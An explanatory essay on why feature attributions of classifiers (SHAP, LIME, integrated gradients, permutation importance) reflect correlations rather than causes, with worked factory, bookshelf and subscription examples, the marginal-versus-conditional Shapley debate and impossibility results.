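# Why feature attributions of classifiers show correlations rather than causes, and how experts can test them

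## Prediction, causes and two kinds of failure

Feature attribution methods explain a trained classifier's output by measuring how much each input changed a prediction. People often read the result as a list of what caused the predicted event. In a simulation in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025), insulin prescription was the strongest predictor in a classifier of kidney disease, but stopping insulin would not prevent any kidney disease.

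A *classifier* is a trained model that gives each case a probability of belonging to a class, as a spam filter gives each email a probability of being spam. A *feature* is one measured input, such as the number of links in the email. An *attribution* is a number for one feature's share in a prediction. For example, the number of links might account for 30 of the percentage points by which an email's spam probability exceeds the average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, uses the word only for splitting a single prediction into per-feature contributions. One popular attribution, the Shapley value, is the feature's added contribution averaged over every order in which the features can be added.

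### Causal terms

The causal vocabulary is older and comes from outside machine learning. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) defines a cause as something that changes an outcome when it is perturbed. Its running example is an imaginary study that repeatedly finds, in large samples, that people with more bookshelves have less gum disease. This is because people with more money and education buy more books and also see a dentist more often, not because bookshelves protect gums.

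A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Here, arrows run from social position to bookshelves and to gum disease, but no arrow connects bookshelves and gum disease. Social position is a *confounder*, a common cause of the feature and the outcome. The link between bookshelves and gum disease is a *spurious association*, a statistical relation that does not come from the feature's effect on the outcome. If social position protects against gum disease partly through what people know about oral hygiene, that knowledge is a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause acts.

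A *collider* is a common effect of two variables. Holding a collider fixed, or selecting cases by it, makes its causes look related. Gum disease is a collider, since both plaque and a faulty immune response can cause it. Among patients with the disease, someone with very clean teeth probably has the immune problem, even if plaque and immunity are unrelated in the general population.

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside the system, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. For example, a charity that gives away bookshelves by lottery intervenes on bookshelf ownership, because the winners get bookshelves whatever their income.

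### Three questions behind one "why"

Suppose a factory's classifier gives a pump an 85% probability of breaking down within a week, and vibration has the largest attribution. The pump breaks down. An engineer who asks why may want to know why the classifier gave such a high probability, or why the pump broke down.

One question is why the classifier gave 85%. The evidence comes from the classifier itself, so anyone with access can change the vibration reading, run the classifier again and compare the outputs without visiting the pump.

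The other concerns the breakdown, an *outcome failure*, which is the real-world event that the classifier predicts. A worn bearing may have caused both the vibration and the breakdown. If so, mounting the pump on rubber would reduce the measured vibration but wouldn't prevent the breakdown. The evidence here has to be about pumps, and it can come from an experiment or from past records combined with a causal graph that a pump expert is prepared to defend.

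Suppose instead that the pump keeps running for months. This is a *classifier error*. Finding out why the classifier was wrong requires comparing its predictions with known outcomes over many cases, then looking for what distinguishes the wrong predictions from the right ones, such as a loose sensor or a type of pump missing from the training data. The attribution for this one pump will still show that vibration raised the output. But the calculation uses only the classifier and its inputs, so the attribution would have been the same if the prediction had been correct.

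Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give a realistic case for each of the first two questions. An applicant refused a loan wants to know how the bank's model works. A biologist looking for the genes that govern a drug response cares about the biology and uses the model only as a tool for studying it. For the loan case, they trained a model on real lending data, let hypothetical applicants replace their highest-ranked features with average values, and measured how far the predicted odds of default fell. That is a sensible test for an applicant who wants the loan, but it doesn't show whether the same changes would make anyone more likely to repay, which a debt counsellor would need to know.

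Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that explaining a classifier is never enough to explain the phenomenon it predicts, even if the model is perfectly accurate and the explanation perfectly exact. Researchers test a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither test uses the causal structure of the phenomenon, so neither can distinguish a model that shares this structure from one that predicts the outcomes without sharing it. Evidence for that structure has to come from established theory, comparable systems whose workings researchers already know, or interventions on the phenomenon itself. Oh and Jin accept attributions as a source of candidate hypotheses, but even for that they ask for some outside support,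 because a faithful explanation alone cannot distinguish a feature that matters in the world from a useful quirk of the training data.

### Observing and intervening

A well-trained classifier estimates P(Y | X = x), the probability of the outcome Y among cases where X happens to equal x. Anyone deciding whether to change X needs P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y if somebody sets X to x.

Some invented numbers for the bookshelves show how far the two can part. Half of a town is well off; 80% of this half own many bookshelves and 20% have gum disease. In the other half, 20% own many bookshelves and 50% have gum disease. Within each half, shelves make no difference. Write Z for social position. Then

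$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

The formulas differ only in the last factor. Four fifths of the people with many shelves are well off, so their rate of gum disease is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%. Only one fifth of the people with few shelves are well off, so their rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 50% = 44%. A classifier whose only input is the number of shelves should output exactly these figures. Under the intervention, half the people are well off, as in the whole town, so the rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35% whether the charity delivers shelves or takes them away.

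Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, places the two quantities on the lower levels of a three-level hierarchy: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining what would have happened otherwise). *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still lists supervised learning, the kind of training that produces classifiers, on the level of association. Pearl claims that passive observation alone cannot yield an interventional probability, however large the dataset. The second formula above contains only observable quantities, but using it to calculate an interventional probability is justified by the assumptions in the graph, in particular that social position is the only common cause. Because the graph has no arrow between shelves and gums, it has one testable consequence, which is that shelves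 and gum disease should be unrelated within each half of the town. An analyst who does not yet know whether shelves matter has to add that arrow. Every pair of variables is then connected, and as Pearl notes, data cannot test any of the assumptions in such a graph, so the answer depends entirely on them.

Why one particular pump broke down is a question on the third level, because the answer depends on whether that pump would have survived with a new bearing. Experiments on other pumps show what new bearings do on average, but nobody can repeat the failed pump's run with a new bearing. Explaining a single failure therefore requires a model of how pumps fail as well as the average effect.

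Some applied researchers now explicitly distinguish prediction from causation. In *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping*, a clinical study from October 2026, gait speed was one of the features that predicted mild cognitive impairment. The researchers warn that its high attribution reflects only how well it separates risk levels, and that their observational data cannot support the causal claim that walking faster would change the outcome.

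### Why training does not favour causes

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce the gap between its predictions and the recorded outcomes. The error formula contains only the prediction and the outcome, not the direction of any arrow in the causal graph. Under squared error, the best possible prediction for a case is the average outcome among all cases with the same feature values, which is P(Y | X = x), whatever the features are. Two features that carry the same information therefore give the same error, even if only one of them causes the outcome.

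Symptoms are effects of a disease, but they often predict it better than its causes do. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) points out that a model using symptoms assumes no one will intervene on them; once patients take something for their fever, temperature stops being a useful predictor. A feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome can also be useful to a model if it summarises other features. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated subscription renewals in which advertising spending had no effect. Spending was still among the strongest predictors, because it tracked both how much customers used the product and how recently it had been upgraded. Many training methods penalise complexity, which favours using one feature in place of two.

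Measurement error can also lead a classifier to use non-causal features. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) analyzes a linear predictor whose causal and non-causal features share a common cause. The non-causal features get zero weight on average when measurements are exact, but they gain weight when the causal features are measured with noise. By the same reasoning, a classifier can do without data on bookshelves if it has exact data on social position, but bookshelves will improve its predictions if it has only a rough self-report of income.

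A model built on an outcome's direct causes should predict better than other models when conditions change, because the relation between the outcome and those causes stays the same when somebody intervenes on the features. This advantage appears only under the new conditions, so the error on data from the old ones doesn't reveal it.

### Describing, predicting and explaining

Statisticians had a version of this distinction before attributions became popular. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, separates three aims of statistical modelling. Descriptive modelling summarises the structure of data compactly. Predictive modelling produces good guesses about new cases. Explanatory modelling tests causal hypotheses drawn from a theory. The same regression can serve any of these aims, but the aim changes nearly every modelling choice. For instance, barrel characteristics help explain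 a wine's quality, but a forecast made while the grapes are still on the vine can't use them because they aren't known yet. Gaps in a company's financial statements may be an excellent predictor of fraud, even though filling them in would not prevent it.

Shmueli also gives a reason why the true causal model can lose at prediction. The expected squared error for a new case with features x splits into

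$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Bias}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f(x))$$

where the first term is irreducible noise, the second comes from using the wrong form of model, and the third from estimating the model $\hat f$ on a limited sample. Someone testing a theory wants the bias as small as possible. Someone predicting wants the smallest sum. Dropping a real but weak cause adds a little bias and can remove more variance than that, so the "wrong" model sometimes predicts better than the correct one.

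Carriero and colleagues classify explanations of predictive models as description, despite the name "explainable AI". A prediction model reproduces associations in its training data, so an account of how the model works describes patterns in those data. These patterns depend on which variables somebody chose to measure. Developers can build causal knowledge into a model, but Carriero and colleagues argue that the assumptions needed for a causal reading typically hold for at most one variable, such as a treatment.

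The conclusion seems right, but the phrase "by extension" leaves out a difficulty. An attribution describes one model of the data, and several models can fit the same data about equally well. Chen and colleagues note that the lasso, a regression method that keeps few features, tends to pick single genes out of a correlated group. A gene it leaves out can then receive no attribution even though it is nearly as informative as the one it picked.

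### The Table 2 fallacy

None of this is peculiar to opaque models. In epidemiology the second table of an article often lists the coefficients of a regression, all adjusted for one another, and readers take each as the effect of its variable. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named the mistake and worked through a case. Researchers want the effect of HIV infection on the risk of stroke. Smoking and age may affect both, so the model includes them:

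$$\text{log odds of stroke} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{HIV} + \beta_2\,\text{smoking} + \beta_3\,\text{age}$$

If the causal graph is right, β₁ is the total effect of HIV at a given age and level of smoking. In this graph smoking also raises the chance of HIV infection, and because the model holds HIV fixed, β₂ leaves out the effect that smoking has through HIV. β₃ likewise omits the effects of age that run through smoking and HIV.

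If an unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke, β₁ remains valid, but β₂ and β₃ become more misleading, even though the table looks no different. β₂ now mixes the effect of smoking with that of the hidden factor. β₃ is also biased, though less obviously, because smoking is a common effect of age and the hidden factor, so adjusting for smoking creates an association between them. The researchers cannot solve this by dropping smoking from the model, since they need it to estimate β₁ correctly.

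DAGitty's short tutorial *The Table 2 Fallacy* explains that readers can usually interpret at most one coefficient in such a regression as a total causal effect. Estimating several effects takes several regressions, each with its own set of adjustments. The habit of reading several coefficients from one regression causally persists, and *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo, 2026) lists phrases like "independent risk factor" among the unjustified causal readings it encourages.

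Every coefficient in a regression is visible, but reading the coefficients as causal effects still fails. Feature attributions have the same problem. For a linear model, one common version of the Shapley value is the coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, so a chart of attributions ranks the same mixture of total, partial and confounded effects on a single scale.

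## What a Shapley value measures

Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 as a rule for dividing a payoff that several players earn together in a cooperative game. In an explanation of a prediction, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between this prediction and the classifier's average output. If a classifier gives a pump an 85% probability of breaking down and its average output is 20%, the Shapley values divide the difference of 65 percentage points among vibration, temperature and the other features.

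### The formula and its guarantees

Write N for the set of all n features. The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

S is a set of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. The *value function* v gives the prediction when only the features in S are known, so the square bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i is added to S. The features can be revealed one at a time in n! orders, and the fraction weights each change by the share of those orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of what the feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second.

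Shapley proved that no other formula has all four of the following properties, which Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, lists in plain form:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole payoff.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game.

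Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and derived the same formula from a different set of three properties. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every set, the feature's attribution must not decrease. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves again that only one explanation has all three properties.

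These guarantees are weaker than they sound, though they account for much of SHAP's popularity. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the formula is unique only because of additivity, a property that game theorists describe as "mathematically convenient". Additivity suits models that add up their inputs. But if a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, the formula gives every feature an equal share of the output, whatever its value. For example, with inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5.

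More importantly, all the properties concern v. They say nothing about how to get v from a classifier.

### Choosing the value function

A classifier trained on two features needs both of them to produce an output. It has no output for "load known, maintenance unknown", so somebody has to decide what v should be in that case. The two common choices both average the classifier's output over possible values of the unknown features, but they take those values from different distributions:

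$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here f is the classifier, x_S holds the known feature values of the case being explained, and X with the barred S stands for the unknown features, which vary at random. In a table of past records, the conditional version averages f over only the rows that match the case on the known features. The marginal version averages over every row, after overwriting the known columns with the case's values. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". The two agree when the features are independent but usually differ otherwise.

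In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because that is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming independent features, which gives the marginal version. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that the marginal version dominates recent research and the most widely used software, and that Lundberg came to recommend it. The software may therefore compute a different quantity from the one in the 2017 definition.

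### A worked example

Suppose half of a factory's machines run under heavy load. The maintenance team pays an extra visit to 80% of these machines and to 20% of the others. Under heavy load, the risk of failure is 40% without a visit and 30% with one. For the other machines it is 10% and 5%. A classifier has learned these four risks exactly, and its inputs are load and visit. Its average output is

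$$0.5 \times (0.8 \times 30 + 0.2 \times 40) + 0.5 \times (0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 10) = 20.5\%$$

For a heavily loaded machine that had a visit, the classifier's output is 30%. The Shapley values split 9.5 percentage points between load and visit. The value functions are as follows.

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Load only | 35% | 32% |
| Visit only | 17.5% | 25% |
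| Both | 30% | 30% |

Half of all machines get a visit, so the marginal entry for "load only" is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 35. Among heavily loaded machines, 80% get a visit, so the conditional entry is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32. Half of all machines are heavily loaded, so the marginal entry for "visit only" is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 5 = 17.5. Among machines that get a visit, 80% are heavily loaded, so the conditional entry is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25.

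The marginal Shapley values are then

$$\phi_{\text{load}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(35 - 20.5) + (30 - 17.5)\bigr] = +13.5$$

$$\phi_{\text{visit}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(17.5 - 20.5) + (30 - 35)\bigr] = -4.0$$

and the conditional ones are

$$\phi_{\text{load}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(32 - 20.5) + (30 - 25)\bigr] = +8.25$$

$$\phi_{\text{visit}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(25 - 20.5) + (30 - 32)\bigr] = +1.25$$

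Both pairs add up to 9.5 and have all four of Shapley's properties, but the visit lowers the risk in one explanation and raises it in the other.

The sign changes because of the case where the visit comes first. In the marginal version, the visit doesn't change the probability of heavy load, and the prediction falls by 3 points. In the conditional version, learning of a visit raises that probability from 50% to 80%, because the team mostly visits heavily loaded machines, and the prediction rises by 4.5 points. When the load is already known, the visit lowers the prediction in both versions, by 5 points in the marginal and 2 in the conditional. The conditional value is the average of +4.5 and −2, which is +1.25.

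So the conditional value mixes the visit's effect on the classifier's output with the information it provides about load. As a result, the visit feature has a conditional value of +1.75 for a heavily loaded machine *without* a visit, so both having a visit and lacking one appear to raise the risk.

The marginal value has the sign an engineer would expect, but its size is easy to misread. With load held fixed, a visit lowers this classifier's output by 10 points, from 40% to 30%. The attribution is only −4.0 because Shapley values compare the machine with the average over all machines, half of which also had a visit. An unvisited machine under the same load has a marginal value of +4.75 for the visit feature, so the two machines' values differ by 8.75 points. The remaining 1.25 of the 10 points are in the attribution for load, which is +14.75 without the visit and +13.5 with it, although the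 load is the same. The load attribution changes because a visit lowers the predicted risk by more points under heavy load than under light load, and the Shapley formula splits this interaction between the two features.

### Causes inside the program

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the marginal version is the right one in principle and not just a convenient approximation. Their example is a program with two binary inputs and the output

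$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$$

In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each equals 1 in half the cases. The program returns x₁ and ignores x₂. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, which is ½ above average. Under the conditional version, learning that x₂ = 1 reveals that x₁ = 1, so x₂ adds ½ when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives x₂ a Shapley value of ¼, the same as x₁. Under the marginal version, x₂ gets zero and x₁ gets the whole ½.

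The conditional result doesn't break the dummy property, since x₂ adds something to v even though it adds nothing to f. Rozenfeld shows that the problem also arises when features are only partly correlated. In a linear model with two standardised features of correlation ρ, a feature with a coefficient of zero still gets a conditional value of ρ/2 times its own value times the other feature's coefficient.

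Janzing and colleagues justify the marginal version with a causal argument. They separate the real property of an object, such as the load on a machine, from the number that somebody feeds into the program. The numbers are causes of the output, since the program computes the output from them. Changing one of these numbers by hand leaves the others as they were, so the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution. In the notation of interventions,

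$$E\bigl[\hat{Y} \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where Ŷ is the program's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function.

This is a sound causal claim, but only about the program. Janzing and colleagues stress that they are "not talking about the causal relation between any features in the real world", and that the output is not a property of the outside world. Their equation holds whatever the causal relations among the real properties are, so nobody needs to know these relations to compute it, and the result can't contain any information about them.

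In the factory example, the value of −4.0 describes how the classifier's output changes when somebody edits the maintenance field in a record. Suppose that visits had no effect, and that within each level of load the team skipped worn-out machines due for scrapping, which were also the most likely to fail. The records could show the same four risks. The classifier and the −4.0 would then be the same, but cancelling every visit would not cause any extra breakdowns. The name "interventional" makes this easy to overlook. The example is also an easy case, because load is among the inputs. If nobody had recorded load, even the marginal value of the visit would be positive.

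Rozenfeld extends the argument to object to the conditional version. With two correlated features, the conditional version's values equal the average of two causal accounts, one where the first feature affects the second and one where the second affects the first. The step of +4.5 points in the factory is thus computed as if the visit had increased the load. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation and that people should avoid it when features correlate, except in variants that take the direction from a causal graph, such as those in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020).

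### The case for the conditional version

The marginal version also has a serious problem, because it runs the classifier on cases that could not exist. If the features are age and possession of a driving licence, overwriting one column produces ten-year-olds with licences. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, where the third is the product of the other two. Almost every artificial case breaks that rule. Such cases never appeared in the training data, so the classifier's outputs for them are arbitrary, but those outputs still enter the average.

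In the factory, all four combinations of load and visit occur. If the team visited every heavily loaded machine, the classifier would have no data on unvisited machines under heavy load, and the marginal value for "load only" would partly depend on a guess. Kumar and colleagues also describe how others exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate illegally on real cases but behave differently on artificial ones, so that the SHAP values look fair.

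Kumar and colleagues do not recommend the conditional version either. It requires a model of how every subset of features relates to the rest, and its results depend on which columns are included. For example, adding a copy of the visit column to the factory's records lowers the conditional value of load for the same machine from 8.25 to 7.17. Each visit column gets 1.17, so the visit's total rises from 1.25 to 2.33 points, even though the machines and the predictions have not changed. In the marginal version, a copy that the classifier ignores gets zero and does not change the other features' values.

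Some researchers want a feature to get credit for indirect influence. A lender may leave ethnicity out of its model and still discriminate through postcodes. Marginal values for ethnicity would be zero, while conditional values could reveal its connection to postcodes. Chen and colleagues show this effect with health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality without body mass index, and the index still got conditional credit because it correlates with waist circumference and other features in the model.

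Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on whether an attribution should be true to the model or true to the data, and they ran an experiment for each. In the first, on loan data, applicants who changed the features with the highest marginal values lowered their predicted odds of default much more than applicants who changed those with the highest conditional values. For the second, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso and ranked the genes by average attribution. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal one because it gave credit to relevant genes that the lasso had dropped.

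The gene experiment is good evidence that conditional values can help list candidates, but weaker evidence that they find causes, because the simulation contained no unmeasured common cause of the genes and the response, and every gene that mattered was among the features. "True to the data" means true to the associations in the data, and in the factory those associations give a helpful visit a positive sign. Chen and colleagues also found a remedy that doesn't need conditional values. They replaced the lasso with the elastic net, a regression method that spreads weight over correlated features, so marginal values spread the credit too.

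The marginal version seems the better default for someone who wants to know how a classifier works, as long as the artificial cases are not too strange.

### Impossibility results

Even as descriptions of a classifier, Shapley values support fewer conclusions than people draw from them. Kumar and colleagues give a one-feature example:

$$f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$$

If x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the average output is 0. At x = 1 the output is 2, so the Shapley value is +2. The output peaks there, so any change in x lowers it, although a person who sees the positive Shapley value might conclude that a higher x would raise it.

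*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such cases are not rare. Its theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over a reference distribution. Linearity, in the paper's sense, means that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

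Somebody wants to use an attribution to decide between two claims about the model near a given case, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, as neural networks are, and that some of the reference distribution lies outside the neighbourhood in question. Under these conditions, for any attribution and any local behaviour, there is a model that has both. No rule based on the attribution alone can then beat random guessing across all the possible models:

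$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity here is the guaranteed probability of reporting a fall when the output falls, and specificity is the guaranteed probability of not reporting a fall when it rises. Guessing by coin toss gives ½ for each.

The proof works by changing the model's outputs for cases far from the one being explained. Because completeness makes the attribution depend on the average output, these changes can shift the attribution to any number without affecting the model's behaviour near the case. The same construction shows that a feature can have an attribution of zero even when the model uses it.

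This is a worst-case result. It does not apply to linear models, for which attributions do recover the local behaviour, or to features with only a couple of values, such as the factory's visits. Real training might also not produce the kinds of models used in the proof. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment, which suggests that the theorem matters in practice, at least for neural networks.

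*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a different impossibility result. Attributions to single features cannot faithfully represent even very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, but attributions to groups of features can.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing an exact question, then running the model on many altered inputs. For a smooth enough model with ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitivity of a given size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single feature of a single pump, an engineer can plot the classifier's output against vibration. Very small networks can also be analysed with exact logic. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) use logic solvers to find a set of pixels that guarantees the classification of a handwritten digit, where removing any pixel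 would lose the guarantee. This rules out completely irrelevant features, but as with marginal Shapley values, the causal model describes only the network.

### Estimation error

For n features, the formula involves 2ⁿ sets of features, which is more than a million when n is 20. Efficient exact methods exist for models built from decision trees. For other models, software usually samples some of the sets and estimates the averages from a limited number of reference cases, so two runs can give different attributions for the same prediction. Chen and colleagues found that estimates of conditional values converge more slowly as features become more correlated.

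Researchers also use SHAP to study a population rather than one particular classifier, often averaging the absolute SHAP values over many cases to rank the features. This introduces another error, because the classifier only estimates the true probabilities. Whitehouse and colleagues show that the classifier's errors bias the ranking, which makes ordinary confidence intervals invalid. They construct corrected estimates with valid intervals, but their method requires that the mixed cases used by the marginal version could occur, so it fails for data like the ages and driving licences.

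Better statistics make Shapley values more precise but do not change what they mean. The factory example has no estimation error, and the visit still has two values with opposite signs.

### Proposals for reporting

Attributions depend heavily on choices that a chart of them doesn't show, so two proposals from 2026 would have researchers and providers state them. The checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* has ten items for a study to report, including which output it explains (a probability or some other score), the reference distribution, the value function, the number of samples, and the known weaknesses that apply. In its example, a credit model, the entry on weaknesses notes a correlation of 0.71 between income and the ratio of debt to income. If a report on the factory's classifier followed the checklist, readers would at least know which of the two signs to expect. None of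 the ten items requires a causal graph, although the survey lists causal misreading as a weakness.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, want the provider of an explanation to test the conclusions that users are likely to draw. In their example, a doctor sees that a 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22 in a heart disease model. The doctor may assume that similar patients have similar values. If a plot shows higher SHAP values for older patients, the doctor may also assume that the predicted risk rises with age. Günther and colleagues show a case where the plot rises but the patient's predicted risk falls with age, because changing the age also changes the SHAP values of other features. The same effect moved the attribution of the factory's load feature by 1.25 points. The plot is a reliable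 guide only if, for patients like this one, the model is at least approximately additive, meaning a sum of one-feature functions.

An explanation card therefore shows the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients. A band marks the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the provider varies only each patient's age. If the band is wide, the card includes a warning that the plot does not show how the prediction depends on age. This follows the advice to query the model directly. Günther and colleagues restrict the card to a doctor deciding whether to trust the model, and they list the belief that marginal SHAP values reveal real-world relationships as a separate misreading.

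### LIME, integrated gradients and permutation importance

Much of this also applies to other popular methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs for artificial cases near the one being explained. These cases can be as unrealistic as those used for the marginal Shapley value, and the same kind of manipulation works on LIME. With its usual settings, LIME does not have the completeness property, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not cover it. In their experiments, LIME did much better than SHAP on some tables of data but no better than guessing on images.

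Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, follows a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and adds up how the output responds to each feature along the way. It is complete and linear, so the theorem fully applies, and it came close to random guessing in the same experiments. It requires choosing a baseline, just as Shapley values require choosing a value function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work in which switching from a baseline of zeros to one of averages reversed the sign of the attribution for most features.

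Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the classifier's accuracy falls. It gives each feature one number for the whole dataset, so the theorem about single predictions does not apply to it. Shuffling creates the same impossible combinations as the marginal version of the Shapley value. A feature that is only correlated with a cause of the outcome can still rank high.

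## Common causes that reverse or invent an effect

The classifier in the factory example had load as an input. Real records often lack such a column because they were designed for other purposes. Suppose the factory never recorded load, and an analyst trains a new classifier on the same machines with the maintenance visit as its only input.

### The factory without load

The new classifier has two possible outputs, one for visited machines and one for unvisited ones. Training moves each output towards the failure rate in its group. Of the visited machines, 80% run under heavy load; of the unvisited ones, 20% do. The failure rates are therefore

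$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{visit}) = 0.8 \times 30 + 0.2 \times 5 = 25\%$$

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{no visit}) = 0.2 \times 40 + 0.8 \times 10 = 16\%$$

The average output is still 20.5%. With a single feature, the Shapley value is the output minus the average, which is +4.5 points for a visited machine and −4.5 for an unvisited one. The marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same because there are no other features to fill in.

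To find out what visits do, imagine that the team visits every machine, and then that it visits none. Neither policy changes the load, so half the machines run under heavy load in both cases:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid do(\text{visit})) = 0.5 \times 30 + 0.5 \times 5 = 17.5\%$$

$$P(\text{failure} \mid do(\text{no visit})) = 0.5 \times 40 + 0.5 \times 10 = 25\%$$

Visits lower the average risk by 7.5 points, but the classifier's output is 9 points higher for a visited machine. (It is a coincidence that 25% appears in both pairs.)

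The sign flips because the two groups differed in load to begin with. Without their visits, the visited machines would have failed at a rate of 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34%. The visits brought that down to 25%, which is still above the 16% of the unvisited machines, most of which run under light load.

More data would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong sign, because the standard error of the 9-point gap would fall from about 2.5 points with 1,000 machines to about 0.25 with 100,000. A better model would not help either, because 25% and 16% are the true rates in the two groups and no other pair of outputs predicts better. The analyst also could not detect the error from the records, because exactly the same table of visits and failures could come from a factory where all machines carry the same load and clumsy visits raise the risk from 16% to 25%.

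A rough record of load would help only partly. Suppose operators judge the load by eye and are right 90% of the time, whether or not the machine gets a visit. Among machines they record as heavily loaded, 29.3% of the visited ones fail and 30.8% of the unvisited ones. Among machines they record as lightly loaded, the figures are 12.7% and 10.8%. Averaged over both groups, a visit appears to raise the risk of failure by 0.2 points. Adjusting for the recorded load removes a little over half of the original error of 16.5 points, but an analyst might still conclude that visits are useless.

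### Subscription renewals

The subscription simulation by Dillon and colleagues has eight features and several kinds of error, while the factory example has one feature and one missing cause. They generated 10,000 customers and trained XGBoost, a program that adds up many small decision trees, to predict who would renew. The features were the discount, advertising spending, monthly usage, time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, other interactions and the state of the regional economy. They withheld two variables from the model: how much the customer needed the product and how many bugs the customer ran into.

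Because they had written the simulation, they could also measure the real effects. They fixed one feature at the same value for every customer, ran the simulation again, and recorded the average renewal rate. They repeated this for up to 20 values of each feature. This is an intervention in the sense of do(X = x).

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Larger discounts lower the prediction | Small and positive |
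| Advertising spending | More spending raises the prediction | None |
| Bugs reported | More reports raise the prediction | None |
| Economy | A better economy raises the prediction | Positive, much as SHAP shows |

Discount, advertising spending and bugs reported had the largest average attributions of the eight features. A manager who acted on these attributions would have cut discounts, bought advertising and treated bugs as beneficial.

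The errors for discounts and bugs both come from the customer's hidden need for the product. In the published code, one extra unit of need (about one standard deviation) multiplies the odds of renewal by 3.5, before counting its effect through usage. The largest discount, 50%, multiplies them by only 1.19 compared with no discount. The sales force gives bigger discounts to customers who seem less interested. The average discount is about 31% for a customer one unit below zero on the need scale and 19% for a customer one unit above. The large difference in need therefore hides the small benefit of the discount.

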